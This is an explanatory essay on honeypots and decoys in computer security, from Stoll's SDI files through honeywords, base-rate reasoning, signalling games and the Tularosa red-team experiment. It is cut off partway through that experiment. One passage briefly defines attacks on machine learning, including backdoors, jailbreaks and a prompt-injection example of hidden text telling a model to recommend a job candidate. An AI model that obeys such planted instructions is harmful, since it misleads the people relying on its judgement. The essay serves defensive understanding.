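# Honeypots in computer security and against attackers of machine learning systems

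## What is a honeypot, and where did the idea come from?

A honeypot is a computer system, account, file or program feature that a defender sets up for intruders to attack while the defender watches. It has no legitimate use. A company might connect a spare server to its network, give it a name that suggests it holds the payroll, fill it with invented salaries and give no employee a reason to open it. If somebody logs in, the security staff have good reason to suspect an intruder or a prying colleague. Administrators have used the technique against human intruders since the 1980s. Researchers have since adapted it to machine learning, for example by training a deliberate weakness, called a trapdoor, into a neural network so that attackers find that weakness first.

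A decoy is any fake asset that a defender places to attract an attacker. A honeytoken is a decoy made of data, such as a false password, key or customer record, that raises an alert when somebody uses it. A decoy is informative only if it has no legitimate use, attracts attackers, is hard to tell from the real thing, and is monitored.

### Definitions and types

Security specialists never quite agreed on what counts as a honeypot. Pouget, Dacier and Debar (2003), in *Honeypot, Honeynet, Honeytoken*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found none satisfactory. The most popular came from Lance Spitzner, a security architect at Sun Microsystems, who defined a honeypot as a security resource "whose value lies in being probed, attacked or compromised". Pouget and colleagues tested this definition on a firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the outside world. Attackers probe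 firewalls, as their owners expect, but a firewall's main value is the protection it gives, so it should not count as a honeypot. Pouget and colleagues thought Spitzner's commentary on his own definition left the matter unclear. The Swiss engineer Reto Baumann instead required a honeypot to pretend to be a real target. This would exclude one of Spitzner's standard examples, an old, unused server that a company leaves connected while someone logs the traffic to it, because the server is real rather than an imitation.

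Lack of legitimate use is a clearer test in both cases. Connections to a firewall are normal because it has a legitimate use, but the retired server has none, so any connection to it needs an explanation.

Honeypots differ in how much they let an intruder do. *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (Provos, 2004) distinguishes high-interaction honeypots, which an intruder can take over completely and even use to attack other machines, from low-interaction honeypots, which imitate only services that cannot be used to gain full control. A program that shows a login prompt, records every username and password that people type, and always replies that the password is wrong is a low-interaction honeypot. It costs very little to run and exposes its owner to little danger, but it records only login attempts. A real server with a weak password and hidden recording equipment is a high-interaction honeypot.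 The defender can use it to learn the intruder's tools, commands and mistakes, but somebody has to install it, watch it, clean it up afterwards and make sure that the intruder does not use it against third parties.

Provos also distinguished physical honeypots, which are real machines with their own network addresses, from virtual ones, which another machine simulates. Physical honeypots are often high-interaction, which makes them too expensive to deploy at every address on a large network. Bailey, Cooke and colleagues proposed combining the two designs in *A Hybrid Honeypot Architecture for Scalable Network Monitoring* (2004). Low-interaction honeypots would sit in front as filters, so that the high-interaction ones behind them would be exposed to more of the new threats on the internet.

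A honeypot's purpose is separate from how it works. In production use, an organisation places decoys among its own machines to raise an alarm when someone touches them. In research use, the operator wants to learn who the attackers are and how they work. In *HoneyTokens*, a message to a mailing list, Spitzner (2003) argued for production use by contrasting the 5,000 alerts an organisation's detection systems might produce in a day with the five or ten that a honeypot in the same place might produce. He had not measured those numbers and offered them only as an illustration, but they show the appeal of having fewer alerts to check. A month without alerts may be good news for an organisation with a production honeypot, but it gives a researcher nothing to study.

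### Bait for a particular intruder

*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes the first well-documented case. In August 1986, an intruder broke into the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. The staff first suspected a break-in when the laboratory's computer accounts did not balance, because someone had added an account without a billing address. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who worked there, and his colleagues decided to let the intruder continue, and they captured his keystrokes with printers and recorders on the incoming lines. Over the next ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers, most of them at military and defence sites, and enter more than 30.

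They could trace him as far as a German city, but the telephone technicians needed longer to find the individual line than the few minutes he usually stayed connected. The printouts showed that he searched files for words such as "nuclear", "norad" and "sdi", short for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. So the group invented some memos about computing for SDI, full of government jargon, and put them on an obscure machine. Only the files' owner and the system manager had permission to read them, so an ordinary user could not open them by accident, and the group attached alarms to them. They also added form letters from a nonexistent secretary who offered further documents by post.

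The intruder found the files and read them for more than an hour, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace. A few months later, somebody in the United States wrote to the secretary, asking to join the fictitious mailing list and requesting classified information. Stoll took this as a sign of espionage, since the address could only have come from the man in Germany.

The laboratory had already known about the intruder for months, so the files did not detect him, but they held his attention and revealed his purpose. Both effects depended on the group having studied him first. Stoll later told the story in a popular book, *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989).

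In 1990, before he had an intruder to watch, Bill Cheswick began adding fake services to the gateway he looked after between AT&T Bell Laboratories and the internet, mostly to find out how often strangers tried to break in. His 1992 paper, *An Evening with Berferd*, lists the lures, including a fake password file whose passwords, once cracked, read "why are you wasting your time". Some lures worked poorly. Finger, a service that gives out information about a machine's users, drew about a dozen requests a day, most of them legitimate. Cheswick ended up answering the general queries and raising an alarm only for requests about specific accounts that did not exist.

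In January 1991 someone tried to obtain the password file through an old flaw in the mail program, and Cheswick sent him a fake one. When the man came back on a Sunday evening and submitted commands to create an account for himself, Cheswick decided to imitate the computer by hand. He could not answer as fast as a machine, so he pretended that the gateway was slow and badly run. He made up further rules as the intruder's commands required them, such as that there was no "talk" program and that one essential program was stored in an unusual place. He had to keep all this consistent, and shortly after midnight he was tired and wondering how much effort it was worth. The intruder, whom Cheswick called Berferd after the account he had attacked, carried on without him and at one point tried to delete every file on the machine.

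Cheswick and his colleagues then built a more permanent system, which they called the Jail, using chroot, a Unix facility that confines a program to one branch of the file system. They removed commands that would have revealed the confinement, added believable files and logged each session. They did not find the result very convincing, but Berferd seemed to think it was just a strange machine and used it anyway, partly as a base for probing other people's computers.

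Cheswick concluded that the Jail had not been worth the effort, because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. He recommended using a throwaway machine with real security holes, and a second machine on the same cable to record everything. His group cut the transmit wire on their recorder so that it could not send a packet that would reveal its presence. His colleague Steve Bellovin had already built a sacrificial machine of this sort, but they never managed to lure anyone interesting to it.

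Neither Stoll nor Cheswick used the word "honeypot", as O'Reilly's *Future of Honeypots* points out. Pouget and colleagues credited Spitzner with introducing it in 2001, but the word seems to be older, since a Honeynet Project book from the same year already explains what a honeypot had traditionally been.

### Decoys as software

Fred Cohen packaged deception as software that other people could download, called the Deception Toolkit. O'Reilly's *The History of Honeypots* dates version 0.1 to 1997, and Cohen (1998) announced the toolkit on 9 March 1998 in a message archived as *Fred Cohen's The Deception ToolKit (fwd)*. The toolkit made a computer appear to have many widely known vulnerabilities. When an attacker tried to exploit one, a script returned the kind of output a vulnerable machine would produce, even a fake password file that the attacker could waste hours trying to crack. The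 defender also got a record of the attempt, possibly before the attacker reached a real vulnerability. Stoll had used fake documents and Cheswick a fake machine, while Cohen faked the vulnerabilities themselves, as trapdoors in neural networks also do.

Cohen set aside a network port on which a computer would declare that it was running deceptive defences. The port was number 507 in the announcement and 365 on his home page for the *Deception Toolkit*. He expected wary attackers to check this port and go elsewhere, so that in time the declaration alone would keep many of them away. Some defenders would leave the declaration off and catch the attackers who relied on it. Cohen expected that, with wide adoption, attackers would need 100 times the effort to break into systems. He gave no measurements to support that figure, which assumed that honeypots would become more popular than they did.

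Commercial products followed, beginning with CyberCop Sting, whose development started in 1998. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, examined what was available and found that none of it met their needs. InformIT's *Honeynet Project*, a chapter from the group's book, gives the reasons:

- The Deception Toolkit could provide information only about vulnerabilities that were already known, because it worked by imitating known ones.
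- CyberCop Sting could make one machine look like a whole network of, say, 15 systems, but behind the login screens there was no operating system for an intruder to use.
- Recourse Mantrap ran a real operating system inside another one, but it limited buyers to the systems that the vendor supplied and did not stop an intruder from attacking outsiders.

Most of these products also left signs by which a moderately skilled attacker might recognise them.

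The group wanted to see what intruders did after taking over a machine, including by methods that no one had described yet. They therefore built a network, which they called a honeynet, from the same systems that people ran elsewhere on the internet, without emulating any of them. They recorded the intruders from beginning to end and added controls to prevent them from using the network to launch further attacks. This was essentially Cheswick's throwaway machine expanded into a network, with those controls added. Spitzner, whom Pouget and colleagues cite, described honeynets as the extreme of research honeypots because they offer the most to learn and carry the highest risk. Pouget and colleagues objected that some later honeynets ran on virtual machines, so the claim that they emulated nothing was no longer strictly true.

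Niels Provos, then at Google, wrote Honeyd, a program that simulates many computers at once but each in less depth. It answers network traffic sent to thousands of addresses that no real computer uses. The network's router passes any packet for such an address to the machine running Honeyd. Honeyd looks up which simulated computer is assigned to that address, and a script for the relevant service, such as a web server, composes a reply. A component called the personality engine then alters technical details of the outgoing packet so that it resembles the output of a particular operating system.

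That last step is needed because attackers use tools such as Nmap, which sends test packets to a computer and identifies its operating system by comparing the responses with a database of "fingerprints". Provos based the disguise on Nmap's own database, so that his simulated machines would pass the tests attackers would run. In his evaluation, the disguise deceived the fingerprinting tools, and one computer with a 1.1 GHz processor handled more than two thousand connections a second. He acknowledged the drawback that an intruder never gets a complete system to work in, so the defender never sees what the intruder would have done with one.

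The number of honeypots mattered, particularly against worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine on their own and often choose addresses at random. The internet's older addressing scheme has about 4.3 billion addresses. A worm that is equally likely to choose any of them needs 4.3 billion attempts on average to hit a single honeypot, but only about one million to hit any of 4,096. Many worms send their code only after a machine accepts the connection, so a simulated web server can capture code that a silent, unused address would miss.

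### Decoys made of data

In February 2003, in a mailing-list discussion of intrusion detection, Augusto Paes de Barros asked why defenders should use only computers and networks as honeypots when accounts, documents and other information could also serve. He called such items honeytokens. Spitzner forwarded the message to the honeypots list and then developed the idea in an article for Symantec (2003). Spitzner said that only the name was new. Stoll's SDI files were honeytokens, and Spitzner had read that map-makers insert nonexistent towns and roads to catch competitors who copy their maps.

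Spitzner's main example is a hospital where hundreds of employees have authorised access to a database of perhaps millions of patient records. It is very difficult to write rules for which employee may look at which patient's record, so the hospital adds a fake record under the name John F. Kennedy. No doctor or nurse needs to open it, because the patient does not exist, but an employee browsing for interesting patients will probably be tempted. The hospital only has to watch that one record. A false credit card number in a customer database works the same way. Because the number is unique, a network monitor needs only one line of configuration to raise an alert whenever the number crosses the network.

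Honeytokens can also lead an intruder to a honeypot. Spitzner imagined a fake email to a company's finance chief containing the address and password of a supposed financial server that is really a honeypot. Anyone who logs in there has been reading the chief's mail. If each executive receives a different password, the one used to log in shows whose mailbox was read. Spitzner warned that the person may just be an employee who opened the wrong file by mistake, and that an organisation would need other evidence to establish intent.

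Passwords are especially well suited to this kind of trap. A website normally stores each password as a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, which often works because people choose weak passwords. The thief can then log in as the user. Some administrators add accounts for invented users and wait for someone to log in to them, but a thief may be able to tell the invented usernames from real ones. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) extended the trap to real accounts. Its system stores several possible passwords for each user, of which one is real and the rest are decoys called honeywords.

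Suppose a user called mreyes has five entries. The file holds only the hashes of the words in the right-hand column.

| Position in the file | Word that a thief recovers by cracking the hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | copper47kite |
| 2 | marble82tram |
| 3 | window15plum |
| 4 | saddle63frog |
| 5 | pepper29coat |

A separate, well-protected server, the honeychecker, stores only the number 4 for this user. When somebody tries to log in as mreyes, the main computer hashes the password they typed. If the result matches none of the five entries, it refuses the login. If the password is "saddle63frog", the main computer finds a match in position 4 but has no record of which position is correct, so it sends the username and the number to the honeychecker, which confirms the match. If the password is "marble82tram", the number sent is 2, and the honeychecker raises an alarm. The user has never seen that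 password, so the person typing it has very probably cracked the stolen file. The operator can then block the account, or let the login appear to succeed and lead the thief into a honeypot.

The honeychecker never receives a password. A thief who steals only its database gets a list of small numbers, but one who also steals the password database learns which entries are genuine, leaving the site no better protected than it was before it adopted honeywords.

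How well this works depends on whether the thief can pick out the real word. Juels and Rivest expressed this as a game in which the thief sees all *k* words and either names one or declines to play. A method for producing honeywords is "ε-flat" if the best possible thief who plays wins with probability ε. A blind guess wins with probability 1/*k*, so ε can't be smaller than that, and a method that reaches 1/*k* is perfectly flat. Juels and Rivest recommended 20 words for each user. With a perfectly flat method, the thief then has a 5% chance of choosing correctly and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. A thief who tries two accounts has a 1 in 400 chance of getting into both unnoticed.

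Real methods will fall short of that. If a user's password is the name of a football club followed by a year, and the other 19 words are random strings, a thief can easily pick out the real one. But imperfect decoys are still useful when the thief wants to exploit many accounts. Juels and Rivest considered even a 25% chance of detection useful, and at that rate someone who logs in to ten accounts would go undetected only about 6% of the time. The scheme assumes that the thief takes the file and leaves, so it offers no protection against an intruder who stays on the system and watches people choose new passwords.

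### Why deception products stayed optional

*Future of Honeypots*, from Spitzner's book of the early 2000s, notes that the security community had been slow to adopt the technique. Two decades later, little had changed. Security frameworks, contracts and insurance policies have generally not required decoys, and a team with limited staff attends first to what they do require. In 2018 Josh Zelonis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, attributed the lukewarm reception to deception products being one more thing on the network to deal with. Gartner's Augusto Barros advised buyers in 2019 to check vendors' claims about how many working hours upkeep would take. Budgets for decoys are also hard to justify, because a decoy that works properly may do nothing visible for months, and a manager can easily mistake that for idleness.

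Larger companies bought most of the specialist vendors. Zscaler agreed to buy Smokescreen in May 2021, and in 2022 SentinelOne bought Attivo, Proofpoint bought Illusive and Commvault bought TrapX. David Holmes of Forrester commented that year that deception technology had never taken off on its own. Several products for managing identities and network access now include decoys, so a customer can plant a false account without buying and maintaining a separate system.

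Interest in honeypots has grown again since 2025, largely because AI has made attacks faster and defenders worry about intruders that are AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out many steps on their own. In 2025 Gartner recommended advanced deception, among other measures, against such attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran trials and saw a compelling case for wider use. In 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued its first detailed guide to decoys, and in March the start-up Tracebit raised $20 million.

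Decoys are still not compulsory. In May 2026 the American standards institute NIST listed them among enhanced requirements for protecting sensitive government information, but said it did not expect agencies to select every item. In a 2026 briefing on AI-driven attacks, the Cloud Security Alliance, the training organisation SANS and others ranked deception ninth of eleven actions. They suggested starting it within 90 days, and starting most of the critical actions that week. Evidence that could change these priorities is slow to appear. Most organisations in the British trials believed that deception could be valuable, but figures on results were not readily available, and 90% of participants would not announce publicly that they used it. Secrecy makes sense for each organisation because a decoy works better if intruders do not expect it, but it leaves other potential buyers with little evidence.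 Decoys built into products a company already uses are probably more likely to be adopted than those that need their own budget.

### The attacks on machine learning

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, and attackers can exploit this in several ways. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera system read it as a speed limit. Data poisoning means tampering with the examples the model learns from. Spammers might report thousands of their own messages as legitimate mail until the filter lets them through. If the tampering installs a hidden rule that makes a chosen pattern (the trigger) produce a chosen output, the result is a backdoor. A face recognition lock with a backdoor could work normally except that it opens for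 any stranger wearing a certain pair of glasses. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by training another on its answers. A competitor might send a paid translation service millions of sentences and use the replies to build a rival service.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation meant to make the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask for a bedtime story that includes the recipe for a poison. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model may obey them. A job applicant could write "recommend this candidate" in white letters on a white page. A human recruiter would not see the words, but a model sorting the applications would process them.

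In AI safety research, "honeypot" also means a test in which developers tempt their own model to misbehave. The developers are observing the model rather than an outside attacker.

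## Why is contact with a decoy evidence of an attack?

Someone who opens a decoy server full of invented salaries hasn't stolen or damaged anything, so the alert is useful only for what the defender can infer from it. That inference depends on how often intruders open the server compared with everyone else. If intruders open it fairly often and innocent people almost never do, whoever triggered the alert is probably an intruder.

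The comparison depends on the four conditions. Innocent people rarely open the server because it has no legitimate use. Intruders open it much more readily because it attracts them and they cannot tell it from a real server. The defender finds out when they do because somebody monitors the server.

### When a condition fails

*Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) describes any user of a honeypot other than its administrator as "unauthorized by definition and probably malicious". The owner can ensure that these users are unauthorised by giving nobody permission, but can only guess whether they are malicious. An employee may mistype an address, a backup program may copy every file it can reach, and the company's own security scanner may check every machine for missing updates. Most requests to Cheswick's fake finger service were legitimate, so he could infer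 almost nothing from any one of them.

An owner can reduce innocent contact by making the decoy hard for ordinary users to come across. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* recommends having as few links to a honeypot as possible. But this can also hide the decoy from intruders, and a decoy that nobody touches produces no evidence. Bellovin's sacrificial machine at Bell Laboratories had this problem.

In *Deception for Computer Security Defense*, Yuill, Feer and colleagues (2004) developed bait files called honeyfiles and tested them on a honeynet. A honeyfile sits on a file server under a name such as "passwords.txt", and the server alerts its creator when somebody opens it. The name attracts intruders because they already want passwords. Yuill and colleagues advised building a deception around something the target already plans or wants to do, since he then needs much less persuasion. They also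 warned that a clever honeypot might attract the wrong people, such as a crowd of amateurs running attack programs that others wrote. Their alerts would all be true, but an organisation worried about a spy would have to search through them.

If intruders can recognise a decoy, the defender catches only the careless ones. The defender may not notice that others are avoiding it, because the alerts that still arrive are genuine. Yuill and colleagues recommended using as little falsehood as possible and placing the bait within the real network, so that the real machines around it make it more believable. The defender also needs a private record of which items are false to avoid being deceived by them.

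Someone has to read the monitoring log and judge what an alert means. A honeyfile's alarm goes to the user who created the file, who will know whether they just opened it by mistake.

An owner soon notices if a decoy has a legitimate use, because innocent people keep setting it off. The other failures produce no alerts, which is also what the owner expects when nobody has broken in.

### How much does an alert prove?

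Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test detects 99 of them, but about 10,000 healthy people also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

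The same problem affects intrusion detection. Suppose a company's ordinary detector examines 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, of which 10 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The company also has a decoy. One intruder a month gets into the network, 40% of intruders touch the decoy, and somebody touches it innocently once every 100 days.

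| | Ordinary detector, in one day | Decoy, in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 10 events | 1 intrusion |
| Share of attacks that raise an alert | 99% | 40% |
| True alerts | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Precision (true alerts ÷ all alerts) | about 1% | about 57% |

The decoy misses more than half of the intruders, but its alerts are over fifty times as likely to be real as the detector's. The detector must classify a million events, nearly all of them harmless. The decoy avoids most of this classification because harmless events almost never reach it.

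Axelsson showed that the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate. He assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. If it caught every intrusion but had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

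Even when a decoy raises few false alarms, a large share of its alerts can be false. In the example, three out of every seven are innocent, and the precision depends heavily on the assumptions. If innocent contact happens once in 1,000 days, precision rises to 93%. If the company suffers one intrusion a year instead of one a month, precision falls to about 10%, even though the decoy is the same. Honeypots produce far fewer alerts, as Spitzner points out, but we can't infer from this how many of those alerts would be real.

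Some decoys are easier to touch by accident than others. Hardly anyone types a honeyword by accident, and The Register (2014) called logging in with one a reliable indicator that somebody had accessed the password table. A shared folder named "Salaries" may tempt honest employees as well as intruders. Harmless inputs can also set off the trapdoors that defenders plant in neural networks.

Staff still have to decide what to do with doubtful alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert from an ordinary detector is expensive, but a detector is useless if its owner ignores it. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Axelsson expected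 security staff to ignore such an alarm even if they had time to investigate every warning.

A decoy with 57% precision is uncomfortably close to that level. But the decoy in the example raises an alert only about once every six weeks, so staff are less likely to tire of it. They can also look for more evidence before taking drastic action. If the same account opens a second, unrelated decoy an hour later, a mistyped address is no longer a likely explanation.

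### How little does silence prove?

Suppose that 10 of the 100 hosts on a network are decoys and that an intruder opens five hosts at random. The chance that all five are real is

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.58,

so the intruder meets a decoy about 42% of the time. If intruders recognise and avoid half of the decoys they meet, each choice has only about a 5% chance of raising an alert. The chance of at least one alert in five choices then falls to about 23%.

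A defender whose decoys raise no alerts should therefore feel only slightly safer. Suppose she initially saw a 10% chance that an intruder was on the network and had opened five hosts. The lack of alerts should lower that estimate to about 6% if intruders cannot recognise the decoys, and only to about 8% if they recognise half of them.

Axelsson pointed out that when an ordinary detector raises no alarm, it is almost always correct, because nearly all events are harmless. In his example, a broken detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly.

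More decoys improve the odds, but the defender needs many. If intruders each open five random hosts, 37 of the 100 hosts would have to be decoys for 90% of intruders to open at least one. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* treats honeypots as a limited resource, which makes their placement important. If better bait or a better location doubled the chance of choosing a decoy each time, about two-thirds of intruders would open at least one of the original ten.

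But real intruders do not choose at random. A worm that tries every address will reach all ten decoys, while an intruder who follows an employee's usual connections may reach none.

### What if the attacker expects decoys?

An attacker who knows that some machines may be honeypots can take this into account, and the defender can plan for it. Researchers study this problem with signalling games, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message that may be false. The receiver then forms a belief and acts on it.

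Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, modeled the defender as the sender in a signaling game. The defender can disguise a honeypot as a real system, or a real system as a honeypot. The attacker sees how each system appears and decides whether to attack it. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, reviewed 24 articles and credited Carroll and Grosu's with inspiring several others.

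Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, gave numbers for a game of this kind. The units are arbitrary.

| Type of machine | Attacker strikes | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | Defender −10, attacker +15 | Defender +1, attacker 0 |
| Honeypot | Defender +5, attacker −22 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

A disguise does not change any of these payoffs, so it matters only if it changes what the attacker believes. Game theorists call such a message "cheap talk".

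Suppose the defender has ten machines, three of them honeypots, and labels them all honestly. The attacker attacks the seven real systems and gains 105, while the defender loses 70. The defender would do better to swap the labels, but an attacker who expects this will stop believing the labels. Honest labelling is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium neither side can gain by changing only its own plan.

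There is an equilibrium in which the defender makes all the machines look alike. The attacker can then rely only on the proportion of honeypots. If three of the ten are honeypots, striking everything gains him 7 × 15 − 3 × 22 = 39, so he strikes. If five are honeypots, he would lose 35, so he withdraws. In general, when a share *h* of the machines are honeypots, he strikes if

15(1 − *h*) > 22*h*,

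which means that *h* must be below 15/37, or about 40.5%. The defender's average payoff per machine jumps from −4 with 40% honeypots to about +0.6 with 41%.

The change should be more gradual in practice than in the model, which has one attacker who knows the exact share of honeypots and calculates correctly. Real attackers have different aims and different guesses about the share, so some would leave sooner than others. But the game shows that decoys can protect real systems even if no attacker touches the decoys. Above the threshold, the attacker stays away and the honeypots record nothing, so a lack of records may mean that the decoys have worked.

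Other versions of the game give the defender reasons to be more honest. Carroll and Grosu found equilibria in which the defender benefits from revealing part of the truth. The survey by Pawlick and colleagues also describes a model by Çeker and others in which disguises cost money. If disguises cost enough, the defender may prefer to label every machine truthfully.

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) applied the approach to computers that control physical equipment. It again found that the outcome depends on the share of honeypots, which falls into three distinct ranges, and calculated the best share for the defender. In its model, the attacker and defender can reach the defender's best outcome by repeatedly responding to each other's past behaviour, as long as the share stays close to that value.

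Attackers can also test a machine before striking, and Pawlick and Zhu found that this sometimes benefits the defender as well. Suppose there are 100 machines that all appear to be real systems, but 40 are honeypots. Without a test, the attacker strikes them all. Under Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs, he gains 20 and the defender loses 400.

If the attacker now has a test that flags 80% of the honeypots but also wrongly flags half of the real systems, it will flag 32 honeypots and 30 real systems. His best choice is to avoid all of those and attack the other 30 real systems and 8 honeypots, which gains him 274. The defender now loses only 230, because the attacker avoids the 30 real systems that were wrongly flagged.

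This calculation assumes that the defender does not change the disguises in response. In the full game the defender would, and Pawlick and Zhu found that with 40% honeypots and a test of this quality, there is no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one fixed plan. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) examined the full game in more detail in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. They found that the defender sometimes benefits even when the attacker's test is highly accurate, and proved that a test designed to catch most disguises encourages more honest labelling than one designed to avoid false alarms.

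### Fake honeypots

Rowe and colleagues proposed scaring attackers away from real systems by disguising those systems as honeypots. The owner of such a fake honeypot might leave the names of known honeypot tools on the disk, run unexplained processes, and store most of the normal files elsewhere so that the machine looks little used. Slow responses to commands would suggest hidden monitoring. Rowe and colleagues compared these changes to a vaccination and expected them to work best against smarter attackers, who would notice the signs.

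They calculated when such an attacker should give up. Suppose that he needs one minute to examine a new machine and 30 minutes to take it over, and that a honeypot is worth a fifth as much to him as a real system. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine is a honeypot, its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of a real system. He could take over a real system elsewhere in 31 minutes, so he should stay only if he expects to finish within 0.6 × 31 = 18.6 minutes, or slightly less if he also minds revealing his methods.

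This assumes that honeypots are rare, so the next machine will be real, and that one machine is as good as another. It fits an attacker who is collecting computers for a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one person's control), but not a spy who wants one particular company's files and can't get them elsewhere.

Fake honeypots also work better when few people use them. Rowe and colleagues calculated that if 10% of all machines were fake honeypots, an attacker should test for them only if the test took less than about 26 seconds, and they thought such a fast test was unlikely. They expected testing to become worthwhile if the share reached 50% or more.

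To see how attackers would react, Rowe and colleagues ran a honeynet with deliberately obvious clues to what it was and recorded alerts for 46 weeks. Attacks generally became fewer and less varied, though they rose after interruptions to the network connection. The clues may have scared attackers away, but new machines also seem to attract extra attention at first, and the researchers ran no matching honeypot without the clues for comparison. They did not consider the results conclusive.

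Contact with a fake honeypot is not good evidence of an attack, because the system has legitimate users. It is meant to protect a machine rather than to detect intruders. It could still help real honeypots indirectly, since attackers who learn to ignore the signs of a honeypot will be easier to catch with a real one. A real honeypot can also help protect a working system. *Honeypot Deception Tactics* points out that attackers who have identified a honeypot may keep avoiding its address after the owner has put a working system there.

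### Is this security through obscurity?

Security specialists distrust "security through obscurity", which is protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owners of a widely used system can change a leaked key quickly, but they have to replace the whole system if its secret design leaks. Decoys seem to violate this principle because they work by keeping attackers ignorant. The Register called honeywords a kind of security by obscurity, "but in a good way".

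*A Bodyguard of Lies* (Juels, 2013) discusses secrecy as a property of decoy systems, along with the difficulty of telling decoys from real objects. With honeywords, only the honeychecker's record of which word is real must stay secret, much like a key. Juels and Rivest published the whole design, and a thief may have the stolen password file.

The same division applies to other decoys. The owner must hide which machines, files or records are false, and any key or database that identifies them. The owner can make public both its use of decoys and the software that runs them. A hospital could tell all its staff that some patient records are false, as long as it did not say which ones. If the name of a false patient leaked, the hospital could invent another.

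But the location of a decoy is a much weaker secret than a cryptographic key. Nobody can realistically guess a modern key, whereas if ten of 100 hosts are decoys, an intruder who picks one host at random has a 90% chance of avoiding them. He may also find clues to which hosts are decoys by examining the machines. A decoy therefore cannot replace a password or a firewall, although it can reveal an intruder who gets past them. Employees who know where the decoys are will not touch them by accident, but one of those employees may be the insider the organisation is trying to catch.

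Announcing that decoys exist can even be useful, because attackers can't be deterred by decoys they don't know about. The attacker in Pawlick and Zhu's game withdraws because he knows that more than 40% of the machines are honeypots. Rowe and colleagues suggested that an organisation could get some of the benefit of fake honeypots just by spreading stories about them. But an attacker who stays away leaves no record of his methods, so publicity suits an organisation that wants to deter intruders better than one that wants to study them.

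## Do decoys work against human intruders, and how do intruders recognise them?

Pawlick and Zhu chose the payoffs in their game, so their game cannot show how real people react to decoys or to rumours of them. Researchers have studied this by recruiting red-teamers, professionals who break into computer networks with the owner's permission, and recording how they attack networks that contain decoys.

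### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) described an experiment with more than 130 red-teamers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) then analysed how far 123 of them got. It excluded another 16, mostly because of a late start or problems with data collection.

Each participant worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which had decoys, a warning, both or neither. About half of the participants had 50 decoys added to their network, and about half were told that there might be deception on the network, but not what kind. When a participant scanned the network to find out what was running at each address, the decoys answered almost exactly as the real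 computers did. Nothing else worked on the decoys, and every attempt to break into them failed.

Participants had to collect as much useful information as they could without spoiling later operations, but had no particular file to steal. The researchers measured their progress from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and messages to imaginary teammates. Several real computers and decoys appeared vulnerable to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, so the researchers could compare the same attack across the groups.

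| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported, average per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts from real computers, average per person | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen, group total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
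| EternalBlue failure messages on screen, group total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

The decoys clearly hindered the attackers. Participants who faced them reported far fewer successful attacks and aimed fewer commands at real computers. Of the commands that named a specific address, 52% named a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so we would expect about this share from people who could not tell decoys from real computers.

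The evidence on theft is weaker. Thirteen participants copied valuable files from the network without decoys, and six did so from the network with decoys. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although Ferguson-Walter and colleagues count it as significant in their summary.

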